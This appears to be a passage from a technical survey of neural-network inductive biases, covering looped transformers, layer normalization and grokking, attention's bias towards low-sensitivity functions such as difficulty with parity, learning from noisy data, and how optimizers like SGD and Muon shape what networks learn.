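Looped models look less favourable when measured by overall prediction error. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares looped and ordinary language models of equal depth and puts the value of one extra pass at 0.46, measured in equivalent unique parameters. Much of predicting text is recalling facts, and repeating a layer adds no room to store them.

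These results do not show what each pass computes. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which every intermediate step has a known answer. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the model has to name the node that comes H steps after a given one, for H up to 15. The paper compares a model that runs the same four layers eight times with a model that has 32 separate layers, which have eight times the parameters, using five random starts for each.

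| Learning rate | Looped model: runs that solved the task | 32 separate layers: runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The ordinary model can therefore represent a solution, and training finds it if the learning rate is right. The gap reappeared on a cycle of 32 nodes. In three runs, the ordinary model never learned more than one step. The looped model learned the first six steps in one run, but at most one step in the others.

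Sesodia and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to read the current node from the models' internal vectors. On four-step questions, the nodes became readable one after another in the looped model, a few layers apart. In an ordinary model that solved the task, no node after the starting one was readable in the first 25 layers, and then all four became readable between layers 26 and 30. To check that the looped model uses these intermediate results, the researchers replaced some of its internal vectors partway through with vectors from a question about the same cycle but a different starting node. The model then usually continued the other question's walk and gave that question's answer. Two networks can thus give the same answers by different internal procedures, a difference that a measure of the input-output function cannot detect.

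The comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing weights. The looped model also received a signal indicating which pass it was on, and its layers were initialized to add nothing to their input, whereas the ordinary model started with standard random weights. The largest models had about 26 million parameters, and the task favors the kind of repetition that looping provides.

Looped models can do more when they run for more passes at test time. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that they combine facts in ways that standard transformers struggle with, and that they can follow longer chains of facts with more passes. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports more mixed results, including a large looped model that stopped improving beyond the number of passes used in training.

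Saunshi et al. and Sesodia et al. measured accuracy, not the complexity of the learned functions. Their results most resemble a bias towards short descriptions, because a looped model needs no extra weights to repeat a rule. Parity helps separate this bias from a bias towards low sensitivity, since it has a short description but the highest possible sensitivity. According to *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, earlier work found that looped transformers generalize better to longer inputs on parity and binary addition. Looping may therefore strengthen the bias towards short descriptions while weakening the bias towards low sensitivity. If a goal involves repeating a rule, the argument that training favours goals with short descriptions would be stronger for a looped model than for an ordinary one.

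### How normalization separates weight size from complexity

Larger weights make tanh networks more complex because they push each unit's input into the range where tanh acts like a switch. Layer normalization prevents this. Suppose a layer produces the values 1, 2 and 6. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is about 2.16, so normalization turns them into −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. If all the weights and biases were ten times larger, the values would be 10, 20 and 60. The mean and standard deviation would also grow tenfold, so the normalized values would be the same (apart from a tiny difference caused by the constant that prevents division by zero).

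Teney and colleagues put layer normalization before every activation function in their random networks. Weight size then had essentially no effect on complexity, whichever activation function they used. The weights of such a network can grow during training without directly changing the kind of function it favours.

Layer normalization usually ends by multiplying each value by a learned scale γ and adding a learned offset. These parameters restore control over complexity, with far fewer numbers than a weight matrix. Like weight size, γ has little effect on complexity with ReLU but a large effect with tanh.

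GELU lies in between. For small inputs it is nearly a straight line with a slope of one half, so GELU(0.1) is 0.054 and GELU(−0.1) is −0.046. For large positive or negative inputs it is nearly a ReLU, so GELU(3) is 2.996 and GELU(−3) is −0.004. Raising γ therefore takes a GELU layer from almost linear to almost as sharply bent as a ReLU. Teney and colleagues interpret γ as a way for training to adjust the level of complexity the network is biased towards. Since larger weights made GELU networks only slightly more complex, γ can probably adjust this level only slightly.

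Normalization also breaks an assumption of the theorem on the first escape. The theorem assumes that the output shrinks when all the weights shrink, but normalization rescales values to a standard size. Transformers have both normalization and residual connections, so the theorem does not directly apply to them.

### Where normalization goes in a transformer

Normalization can also affect how quickly a network finds a solution. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, a task known for the delayed generalization called grokking. The models trained on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, for 10,000 passes through the data. The models differed only in where they applied layer normalization.

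| What the model normalized | When it generalized |
|---|---|
| Inputs to the feed-forward layer | Earliest |
| Inputs to the feed-forward layer and to attention | Next |
| Inputs to attention | Slightly before the model without normalization |
| Nothing | Late |
| Inputs to attention's values only | Much earlier than without normalization, but not the earliest |
| Inputs to attention's queries and keys only | Not within 10,000 passes |

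How fast a model fitted the training data did not predict how soon it generalized. To explain why some models generalized sooner, the researchers examined the model without normalization. At each training step, they measured its error again after rescaling every input to the feed-forward layer to length one. While the model was memorizing, this rescaling made the training error much larger, so the model was relying on the lengths of its internal vectors as well as their directions. It relied on this shortcut less as it began to generalize. Normalizing the inputs to the feed-forward layer removes the shortcut from the start.

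Normalizing only the queries and keys has a different effect. The length of these vectors controls how sharply attention focuses, and when normalization fixed that length, the model's attention became concentrated on too few positions. Modular addition needs information from both numbers. In the solution earlier researchers found, the model represents each number as a point on a circle and combines the two with trigonometric identities, so attention has to read both positions.

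All four main variants (the first four rows of the table) ended up with such periodic representations, including the one without normalization. Normalization was therefore not necessary for this solution, but it affected how soon the model reached it. The evidence comes from the vectors that represent the input numbers. Earlier work has found more than one algorithm for this task, so similar vectors do not prove that the rest of the computation was the same.

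The study also tracked the effective rank of the features just before the output, which measures how many independent directions they occupy. Models that generalized earlier also compressed their features earlier. Stronger weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, sped up both generalization and compression. The pattern was similar with three layers, and with RMSNorm, a common normalization variant that rescales values without first subtracting their mean. But these results all come from a single arithmetic task with one exact answer. When several rules fit the data, a change in learning speed could determine which rule a model learns first.

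Looped models may need normalization more than other models do. If a block makes its vectors 10% longer on each pass, they are 21 times as long after 32 passes. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* cites a large looped model that needed an extra normalization step around the loop to get strong results.

### A design built for simplicity

In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) deliberately combined these components for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for example by controlling a simulated robot. Larger networks had often done worse than small ones in this field, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues suspected that the larger networks lacked a strong enough simplicity bias.

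Their design first standardizes each input using its running mean and variance. It then applies a series of residual blocks, each of which normalizes its input before a small ReLU network, and normalizes once more before the output. The residual path lets the input reach the final normalization without going through a ReLU. They scored simplicity bias by drawing 100 random networks, calculating the average frequency of each one's function, and averaging the inverses of these frequencies. Residual connections and layer normalization each raised the score, and combining them raised it further.

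Designs with higher simplicity scores also performed better on a set of difficult simulated humanoid and dog tasks. Compared with a plain network, residual connections raised the average reward by 50 points, layer normalization by 150, and the full SimBa design by 550. On three humanoid tasks, SimBa kept improving as the networks grew from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters, while the plain network got worse. SimBa also had a higher simplicity score than two other recent designs and gained more from extra parameters than they did.

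This does not prove that simpler functions caused the improvement. Lee and colleagues measured simplicity only in untrained networks, because trained networks are hard to compare in reinforcement learning, where the training data change with the agent's behaviour. Residual connections and normalization also make training more stable, which could also explain the improvement. Faster learning is another possible explanation. In the later grokking experiments, normalization made models reach the same kind of solution sooner. The SimBa component tests stopped after a million steps, so a design that learned the same functions faster would also have earned more reward.

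## Attention, gating and sensitivity to single inputs

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, and it does so by averaging. An average over many tokens barely changes when one token changes, so attention favours functions with low sensitivity to single inputs. Gating multiplies signals instead of averaging them, and it makes random networks compute more complex functions.

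### Why averaging dilutes a single token

If an attention head attends equally to N bits and averages their values, its output is the share of ones. Flipping one bit changes that share by 1/N, which is 0.1 for ten bits and 0.001 for a thousand.

A head can counteract the dilution by giving one token a higher score. If a token's score is 5 above all the others, the softmax gives it e^5 ≈ 148 times the weight of any other token. That is 60% of the total weight among 100 tokens, but only 1.5% among 10,000. For the token to keep 60% of the weight among 10,000, its lead would have to rise from 5 to 9.6. Copying the first bit is therefore easy at any particular length, but no fixed lead is large enough for every length.

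Parity is harder because every bit matters, so attending to only a few doesn't help. If a head outputs the fraction of ones among N bits, later layers have to flip the answer each time that fraction changes by 1/N, whereas majority needs only one threshold, at one half.

Layer normalization can amplify small differences because it divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For example, if flipping one input bit changes a vector from (0.001, −0.001) to (−0.001, 0.001), normalization with ε = 0 turns these two vectors into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), magnifying the difference a thousandfold. But this only works if the two entries are almost equal before normalization. If a slightly different bias adds 0.05 to the first entry and subtracts 0.05 from the second, both vectors normalize to (1, −1) and the flipped bit no longer has an effect. A transformer that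 relies on this amplification therefore needs precisely tuned weights.

### Gating

Teney and colleagues also tested gating in their small random networks. Each hidden layer computed

φ(Wx + b) × σ(W′x + b′)

entry by entry, where φ is the activation function and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The second factor is the gate. It blocks the signal when it is near 0 and lets it through when it is near 1. Teney and colleagues found that gating clearly raised the complexity of random networks, by an amount that depended on depth and the size of the weights. This happened even with ReLUs, which otherwise keep random networks simple at any depth and weight scale.

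Multiplication creates new frequencies and addition does not. The sum of a wave of frequency 5 and a wave of frequency 7 contains only those two frequencies, but their product contains frequencies 2 and 12, because

sin(5x) · sin(7x) = ½ cos(2x) − ½ cos(12x)

If every layer multiplies two signals from the layer before, the highest frequency can double each time.

Multiplication also makes parity easy to compute, because the parity of two bits x and y, written as +1 or −1, is their product. A single gate with a value between 0 and 1 cannot reverse the sign of x, but a network can compute the product with two gates. One passes x only when y is +1, the other passes x only when y is −1, and the network subtracts the second result from the first.

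Many current language models use gates in their feed-forward layers. Attention also involves multiplication, because it computes both vectors and weights from the tokens and multiplies them together. This multiplication could raise complexity while attention's averaging lowers sensitivity, so finding the net effect requires measuring whole models.

### Measurements on transformers and LSTMs

Bhattamishra and colleagues provided the first evidence by comparing transformers and LSTMs with random weights, mostly on strings of 20 bits. They estimated each model's sensitivity, which is how often flipping one random bit changes the output. For a function chosen at random, the output changes about half the time. When they drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers had a sensitivity close to zero, while LSTMs had much higher values, though still below one half. With the smaller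 weights normally used to start training, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

Averaging may not explain the whole gap at large weights. LSTMs use tanh and logistic functions, which act like switches when their inputs are large, while layer normalization removes much of the effect of weight size in transformers. An LSTM can also compute parity directly. It carries a memory from one symbol to the next, so it only has to store one bit and flip it whenever it reads a one.

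LSTMs lose this advantage on functions that depend on only a few of the input bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on ten such functions with 10% of the training labels wrong. The transformers generalized almost perfectly, but the LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did poorly on new strings. A bias towards low sensitivity suits these functions. The parity of 4 bits out of 40, for example, has an average sensitivity of 4, compared with 20 for a random function of 40 bits.

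Low sensitivity differs from relying on few tokens. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) separated the two with a training set in which each sequence contained two clues to its label. One was a rare token, and the other was the majority among a larger group of common tokens. A single attention layer could use either clue.

| Copies of the rare token | Common tokens for and against the label | Rule that one changed token cannot overturn | Rule the model learned |
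|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 and 2 | Look for the rare token | Look for the rare token |
| 1 | 12 and 5 | Take the majority of the common tokens | Take the majority of the common tokens |

The model learned the less sensitive rule both times, even when that meant using many tokens instead of one.

### Sensitive functions have sharp minima

A transformer can represent parity, but training rarely finds a solution that works on long strings. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this through the shape of the training loss. They first prove that a transformer needs either large weights or strong amplification by layer normalization to compute a sensitive function. If s is the function's average sensitivity on strings of N bits, then

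C × (average squared amplification) ≥ s / √(N log N) − H/N

where H is the number of attention heads and C grows with the size of the weights. Parity has s = N, so the right-hand side grows roughly as √(N / log N). Going from 100 bits to 10,000 raises it about sevenfold. For copying the first bit, s = 1 and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the bound places no growing demand on the model.

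Strong amplification makes a solution fragile, as in the example with the two-entry vector. Hahn and Rofin measure this by sharpness, the average squared change in a model's output after a small random change to its weights. For parity with outputs of +1 and −1, they prove that if the model is wide compared with its depth, sharpness approaches about 1 as strings get longer, however small the change to the weights. A model that always answered 0 would also have a squared error of 1, so a tiny error in the weights is enough to ruin a parity solution on sufficiently long strings.

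They tested this by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with string length. For the other three functions (majority, copying the first bit and averaging the bits), it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. During training on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped at the moment the loss fell to zero.

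Another experiment connects sharpness to generalization. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, with labels from a random function. The transformers filled in the missing labels in a way that made the whole function less sensitive than the true one. Hahn and Rofin then trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, with labels from either the true function or the filled-in one, and the solutions for the filled-in function were less sharp.

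This supports the idea that transformers generalize with low sensitivity because gradient descent tends to find flat minima. But the theorem describes only the loss, so it is a separate assumption that gradient descent tends to find flat minima. The theory is also limited to encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits apply to models that attend only to earlier positions, as most language models do.

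Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty. For the string 1011, a model can write the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new parity depends only on the previous one and the next input bit, so every step has low sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low with this method even on strings of about 300 bits. As with reversed digits in addition, the output format changes the function the model has to learn at each step.

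Tasks with ordinary tokens can also depend heavily on one input. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) studies a task in which a model reads a star-shaped graph and must output the path to a target node. Changing the single token that names the target changes the entire answer.

### What the normalization constant changes

Kövér and colleagues strengthen this theory by looking at the volume of weight space that a function occupies. They require a model's output to be at least a fixed margin ξ for "yes" and at most −ξ for "no", which excludes models whose confidence approaches zero as strings get longer. They also keep the weights within a fixed range and use the same weights for every string length.

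With ε above zero, Kövér and colleagues prove that no such transformer can compute any non-constant function at every length. Normalization then has limited power to amplify a difference. For ε = 0.00001, a common choice, the limit is about 1/√ε ≈ 316 per layer. Limited amplification cannot make up for unlimited dilution, so flipping one bit changes the output by at most C/N, where C does not depend on the string or its length. If a function is not constant, some pair of strings that differ in one bit must get different answers. Their outputs then have to be at least 2ξ apart:

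2ξ ≤ C/N, so N ≤ C/(2ξ)

Beyond that length, the model must fail on at least one string, for majority as well as for parity and copying the first bit.

However, C can be enormous. It includes every layer's amplification limit, and these limits enter the bound twice, once for each string. With two layers and ε = 0.00001, these limits alone contribute a factor of about 10^10. The theorem can therefore hold for every transformer in use without having a visible effect at the input lengths people work with.

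With ε = 0, amplification has no upper limit, so Kövér and colleagues have to use probability. Normalization amplifies strongly only when all the entries of a vector are almost equal. If the vector has D entries, D − 1 differences must be close to zero at the same time, and randomly drawn weights rarely achieve this when D is large. From this they prove that a random transformer with L layers almost surely has at least

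N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs where no single flip changes the answer, once N is large enough. With D = 4,096 and L = 32, the exponent is about 59. The bound is informative only if D is more than about ten times L, since otherwise the exponent is negative.

Functions with fewer of these inputs than the bound requires, such as parity and copying the first bit, therefore occupy zero volume in weight space. Majority has enough of them that the theorem does not apply to it. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that majority occupies positive volume, but they have not proved this.

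At all sufficiently large lengths, a random transformer has at least one insensitive input with probability 100%, compared with about 63% for a function chosen uniformly at random on long strings. The result therefore does not simply reflect the fact that most functions have insensitive inputs.

Hahn and Rofin's bound gives no reason to expect that copying the first bit is hard, whereas Kövér and colleagues rule out copying it for long strings. The results are compatible because Hahn and Rofin's analysis allows attention scores to grow with the logarithm of the length, while Kövér and colleagues fix the weights once for all lengths. As the example of the score lead shows, attention can pick out one token at every length if its scores grow this way.

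In practice, transformers learn to copy the first bit. Kövér and colleagues trained models on 10,000 strings of 100 bits. All the models trained to copy the first bit or compute majority learned to do so perfectly, while those trained on parity failed. The models used a small ε above zero, so the theorem for that case implies that even the successful ones would fail at some input length. The theorem for ε = 0 concerns random weights, but gradient descent does not draw weights at random and can move towards regions that random draws would miss.

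### Learning the wrong function from noisy inputs

A bias towards low sensitivity can help a model ignore noise, but it can also lead the model to the wrong function. *Trapped by simplicity* tests this by training models on strings in which each bit has been flipped with probability p, with labels from the original, clean strings. It then checks whether the models give correct answers on clean strings.

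Transformers learn some functions from noisy data better than LSTMs do. The paper compared 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs, with varied settings, trained on 2,000 noisy examples of majority functions that depend on 3 or 5 bits out of 20 to 50. At modest noise levels, the median transformer beat the best LSTM. Transformers also learned the parity of 4 bits out of 20 from noisy inputs more often than LSTMs did, although the two did about equally well without noise.

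For parity and majority (over an odd number of bits), the best way to predict the label from a noisy string is to apply the true function to that string. Most functions lack this property. For example, suppose the label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit with probability 0.3. If all three bits are 1 in the noisy string, the chance that they were all 1 in the clean string is only 0.7³ ≈ 34%, so the best guess is 0 for every noisy string.

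| Rule | Correct on noisy strings | Correct on clean strings |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 83.6% | 100% |
| Always answer 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Ordinary validation misses this problem because developers usually validate on held-back data, which contains the same noise as the training examples. In this case, the constant rule would score higher than the true function in validation, and only clean inputs would reveal the mistake.

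*Trapped by simplicity* derives that, for a random function of many bits, noise lowers the average sensitivity of the best rule from 50% of the number of bits to about 43% at p = 0.1 and about 24% at p = 0.3.

The paper then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions, each depending on 5 to 8 bits. The transformers' accuracy on noisy validation data was close to the best possible, with little overfitting, but they typically failed to learn the true function. The failures were worst where noise most reduced the sensitivity of the rule that best predicts the noisy data. This does not prove that the simplicity bias caused them, because in these cases that rule also tended to be more accurate on the noisy data than the true function, so any learner that minimizes its error would favor it.

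To separate the two explanations, the researchers chose a function for which the true rule and a much less sensitive rule are almost equally accurate on noisy data. The transformers learned the less sensitive rule. LSTMs also failed to learn the true rule, but because they memorized the training data. When the researchers added a penalty for low sensitivity to the loss, some transformers learned the true rule. This worked only for a narrow range of penalty strengths, and it mostly failed on another function for which the wrong rule was clearly more accurate than the true one on noisy data.

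The experiments used independent bit flips, often at high rates, whereas text contains other kinds of errors. Still, the results show that a model can reach nearly the best possible validation score without learning the rule that generated the labels.

### Fully connected networks and transformers on noisy parity

Paren compared transformers with fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons) on a different kind of noise, where the inputs are clean but some training labels are wrong. Each correct label is the parity of about half of the d bits in a feature, and the model must learn which bits count. Paren found that transformers performed better with wrong labels, while fully connected networks performed better with large features.

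The two architectures also responded differently to more data. With correct labels and 10,000 training steps, fully connected networks reliably learned features of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples, and up to 22 bits from 80,000. Transformers did best with 8,000 examples and got worse with more. When every training example was new, they failed on all features larger than 10 bits.

The table shows the transformers' accuracy on an 18-bit feature. In the last two columns, the number of training steps rises with the number of examples, so the model trains on each example about 320 times.

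| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, scaled steps | Test accuracy, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

The transformers memorized 2,400 training examples in 10,000 steps but needed more steps to fit 80,000. The drop with large training sets therefore comes from slow training, not from an inability to learn the function. Longer training did not completely remove the slowdown. On a 22-bit feature, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples but 77.1% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps.

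Paren also trained the models on data that contained both easy and hard features. Five small features each predicted the label 60% of the time, and one larger feature predicted it perfectly. With 8,000 training examples, both architectures usually failed to use the perfect feature when it had 10 or more bits. A constant supply of new examples helped the fully connected networks but often made the transformers worse.

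It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from attention. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected networks. They also used weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training), while the fully connected networks used neither. Both techniques discourage memorization, so they could explain some of the transformers' resistance to wrong labels. The learning rates and input formats differed too. Paren acknowledges these differences and presents the results as a comparison of two model families, each with its own settings.

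### Replacements for attention

Vasudeva and colleagues compared architectures more broadly, on images and text. They added random noise to one image patch or token at a time and recorded how often the model's prediction changed. The models for each dataset had similar training setups, but the amount of noise differed between datasets, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Data | Without attention | Transformers |
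|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.083 to 0.367 | 0.001 and 0.005 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing images | 0.045 to 0.056 | 0.010 |
| MRPC sentence pairs | 0.15 (LSTM) | 0.002 |
| QQP question pairs | 0.09 (LSTM) | 0.03 |

Vasudeva and colleagues also tested ConvMixer on CIFAR-10. It divides an image into patches, as a vision transformer does, but processes them with convolutions instead of attention. Its sensitivity was 0.083, about the same as an ordinary convolutional network's, so dividing the image into patches does not explain the transformers' low sensitivity. The gap between architectures was smaller when they spread the noise over the whole input, so the result mainly concerns changes to single patches or tokens.

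They also replaced the softmax in a language model's attention with a ReLU. Sensitivity fell further, from 0.002 to 0.001 on MRPC and from 0.03 to 0.02 on QQP. They suggest that the softmax tends to concentrate a model's attention on a few tokens, which can make it more sensitive to each of them. LSTMs were more sensitive to later tokens than to earlier ones, while the transformers' sensitivity was fairly even across positions.

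State-space models, another alternative to attention, keep a state that they update at each token. In the simplest case, the state is a single number h, and the model replaces it with a·h + x when it reads the input x. An input from n steps ago then contributes a^n times its original value. With a = 0.9, the most recent input has a tenth of the total weight in a long sequence, whether of 1,000 tokens or 100,000. An input from 50 steps ago has only 0.5% as much weight as the most recent one. A token's influence therefore depends on how recent it is, and hardly on the length of the sequence.

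Such a model also has a frequency bias. With a = 0.9, a constant input of 1 builds up to a state of 10, but an input that alternates between 1 and −1 produces a state of size about 0.53. With a = −0.9, the two sizes swap. *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models* (2025) analyses S4D, a design with many such states, and finds that with its standard starting values, most of the variation in its response probably falls in a narrow low-frequency range. Frequency here means how quickly the input changes along the sequence, so a low-frequency bias does not by itself imply low sensitivity to single tokens.

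If a state-space model's multiplier could depend on the token, the model could compute parity at any length by multiplying its state by −1 for every one and by 1 for every zero. The sign of the state would then give the parity. A design that restricts its multipliers to values between 0 and 1 cannot use this method. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (2026) cites an earlier result that neither state-space models nor transformers can represent complex state-tracking problems, which are harder than parity and require a model to follow a situation through many updates.

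## How much of the architecture's bias survives training

Sampling random weights measures an architecture's bias before training. It predicts what a trained network will compute only if gradient descent finds each function about as often as random weights produce it. This is roughly true in small networks with plenty of training data. But the optimizer, the amount of data and the starting weights also affect what a network learns, sometimes more than the architecture does.

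### Random sampling and gradient descent

In an early comparison on functions of bits, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that two variants of gradient descent reached individual functions about as often as random sampling did. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues extended the comparison to images and text in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small batch of examples.

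The researchers trained a fully connected ReLU network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, stopped when it classified all 10,000 training images correctly, and recorded its answers on 100 new images. They defined the network's function by those 100 answers, so there were 2^100 (about 10^30) possible functions. They repeated this a million times from new random weights. To compare training with random sampling, they also needed to know how often randomly chosen weights that fit the training labels would produce each function. Finding such weights by chance is impractical with 10,000 labels, so they used an approximation. The outputs of a very wide random network follow a joint normal distribution, and a formula gives the distribution that remains once the training labels are fixed.

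The two methods agreed closely. The average error was 1.88% for trained networks and 1.61% for sampled ones. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the results under both methods, and their individual probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. When Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch) to a convolutional network, the most accurate function became more likely under both methods.

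Some of this agreement may come from the images. The chance of an error varied a lot between images, and errors on different images were nearly independent, so any two methods that tend to misread the same few digits would produce similar lists of functions.

With very little data, networks trained by SGD generalize clearly better than randomly drawn networks that fit the same data. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew random weights for a small convolutional network until they had 2,000 networks that classified 16 images of zeros and sevens correctly. These networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images, while networks trained by SGD averaged 96.3%. An earlier study by Chiang and colleagues had found almost no difference. Peleg and Hein traced this to the study's large starting weights, which made the training loss tiny as soon as a network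 fitted the data, so training almost stopped. With those starting weights, their own SGD-trained networks scored only 83.6%.

The amount of data may explain the conflict. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* tests this with networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so that the possible networks can be counted. It uses a random walk through weight settings that avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. This shows how many settings have each combination, including combinations that random guessing would never find. The table shows accuracy on new images for the smallest of the three architectures.

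| Training examples | Digits, random weights | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random weights | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap in error rate between random and trained networks falls from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. Random networks start with 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones on both datasets. That ratio falls to 1.4 on clothing but rises to 2.2 on digits, so the two methods do not converge by every measure, at least up to 600 examples.

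Another way to test the idea is to estimate the volume of weight space around a trained network in which its behaviour stays the same. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) finds that this volume is smaller for networks that overfit than for networks that generalize, so randomly sampled weights would be less likely to produce the overfitted solutions.

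Peleg and Hein also used random sampling to separate the architecture's contribution from the optimizer's. If a design change affects random and trained networks alike, they attribute the effect to the architecture. If it affects only trained networks, they attribute it to gradient descent. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied the same question mathematically for matrix factorization, the kind of problem in which a network fills in missing entries of a matrix. The results conflict:

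| Study | Effect of more width | Effect of more depth |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Random networks about the same, trained ones better | Both worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Random networks worse | Random networks better |
| *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* | Random networks mostly better | Mixed |

These studies used different networks and tasks, so a result about width or depth in one kind of network may not hold for another. There is more consistent evidence that the overall level of complexity carries over from before training to after. Teney and colleagues report a strong correlation between the complexity of the functions an architecture computes with random weights and the complexity of those it computes after training. Deep tanh networks with a weaker bias towards simple functions before training also learned more complex functions.

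### Learning one unit at a time

Random sampling does not account for the path that training takes. Zhang and colleagues explain what causes the plateaus described earlier, during which a large network computes only what a smaller one could.

Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached a minimum of its error, so its gradient is zero. The unit has incoming weights u and outgoing weight v. A network with two hidden units computes the same function if both units have incoming weights u and their outgoing weights are 0.3v and 0.7v. Its gradient is also zero. But making the two units different can usually reduce the error further, so this point is typically a saddle. Every minimum of a small network's error has matching points of this kind in larger networks.

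Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical, and the network keeps behaving like a smaller one. Random weights are never exactly identical, but training still passes close to these saddles if one new unit, or one new direction in the data, grows much faster than the rest.

In linear networks, the strongest direction in the data grows fastest. Attention works differently, because its output multiplies several weights from the same head. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a weight v that grows at the rate v², which gives

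v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t)

If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, then at t = 99 the first has reached 1 and the second only 0.083, so a lead of about 10% has grown to a factor of about twelve. The first head learns its part of the task while the others are still close to zero, and then the process repeats with another head.

These two mechanisms lead to different predictions, and simulations confirmed them. If all directions in the data are equally strong, a linear network keeps only the first plateau, but a simplified attention model without the softmax keeps all of its plateaus. Adding heads to the attention model shortens its plateaus because the largest starting values are closer together, while adding units to a linear network has little effect.

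Early solutions are therefore simple in the sense that they use few of the architecture's units, such as neurons, filters or attention heads. A rule that one attention head can compute may need many neurons in another architecture, so the two architectures could learn the same rules in different orders.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the training dynamics only for two-layer networks. Large random starting weights weaken the effect, and tanh networks probably do not show it in general. Two ReLU units with proportional incoming weights act like one, but two tanh units do not, because tanh(2z) is not 2·tanh(z). In deep networks with residual connections, training might add layers instead of units.

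A network can also need many more units to learn a function than to compute it. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, study the parity of k bits chosen from D. About k units are enough to compute it once the k bits are known. But they prove that when gradients are noisy, the variety of features a network needs at the start of training grows at least as fast as D^(k−2). For k = 4, doubling the number of input bits quadruples this bound.

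### A different optimizer

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that whether a network learns one part at a time also depends on the optimizer. Muon is a recent optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. An ordinary update to a weight matrix acts more strongly in some directions than in others. Muon makes the strengths equal, so an update with strengths 4 and 1 would instead have strengths 1 and 1.

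In the earlier example of a two-layer linear network, the direction of strength 4 grew four times as fast as the direction of strength 1. A simplified version of Muon learns all such directions at once, and the time it takes to finish a direction of strength s is proportional to √s, so the weaker direction now finishes in half the time of the stronger one. Muon trains faster because it avoids the saddles, but it also skips the early stages in which the network computes a simpler function.

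The choice of optimizer can change the function a network ends up with. In one experiment, a linear network had seven input formats and seven output channels, joined by a shared middle layer. The task was the same for all 49 combinations of input and output, but the training data covered only 14. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the right answers on the other 35 combinations, and its middle layer had a rank of about four, the minimum for the task. The network trained with simplified Muon memorized the 14 combinations and did poorly on the rest. Dragutinović and colleagues report that a two-layer transformer trained with Muon similarly failed to generalize to related data.

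Another experiment gave the opposite result under some conditions. Each training image contained a handwritten digit and a single pixel whose position also revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD networks relied on the digit more than Muon networks did, but when it was bright, SGD networks did worse than Muon networks on images without the pixel. SGD favours whichever feature is stronger in the data, which may not be the one the developers want.

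### The amount of training data

More data can also make a network switch from a simple rule to a complex one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as a learner that minimizes

L(p) + N · D(p)

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe rule p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label needed when predicting with p instead of the true probabilities. As N increases, the second term grows while the first stays fixed.

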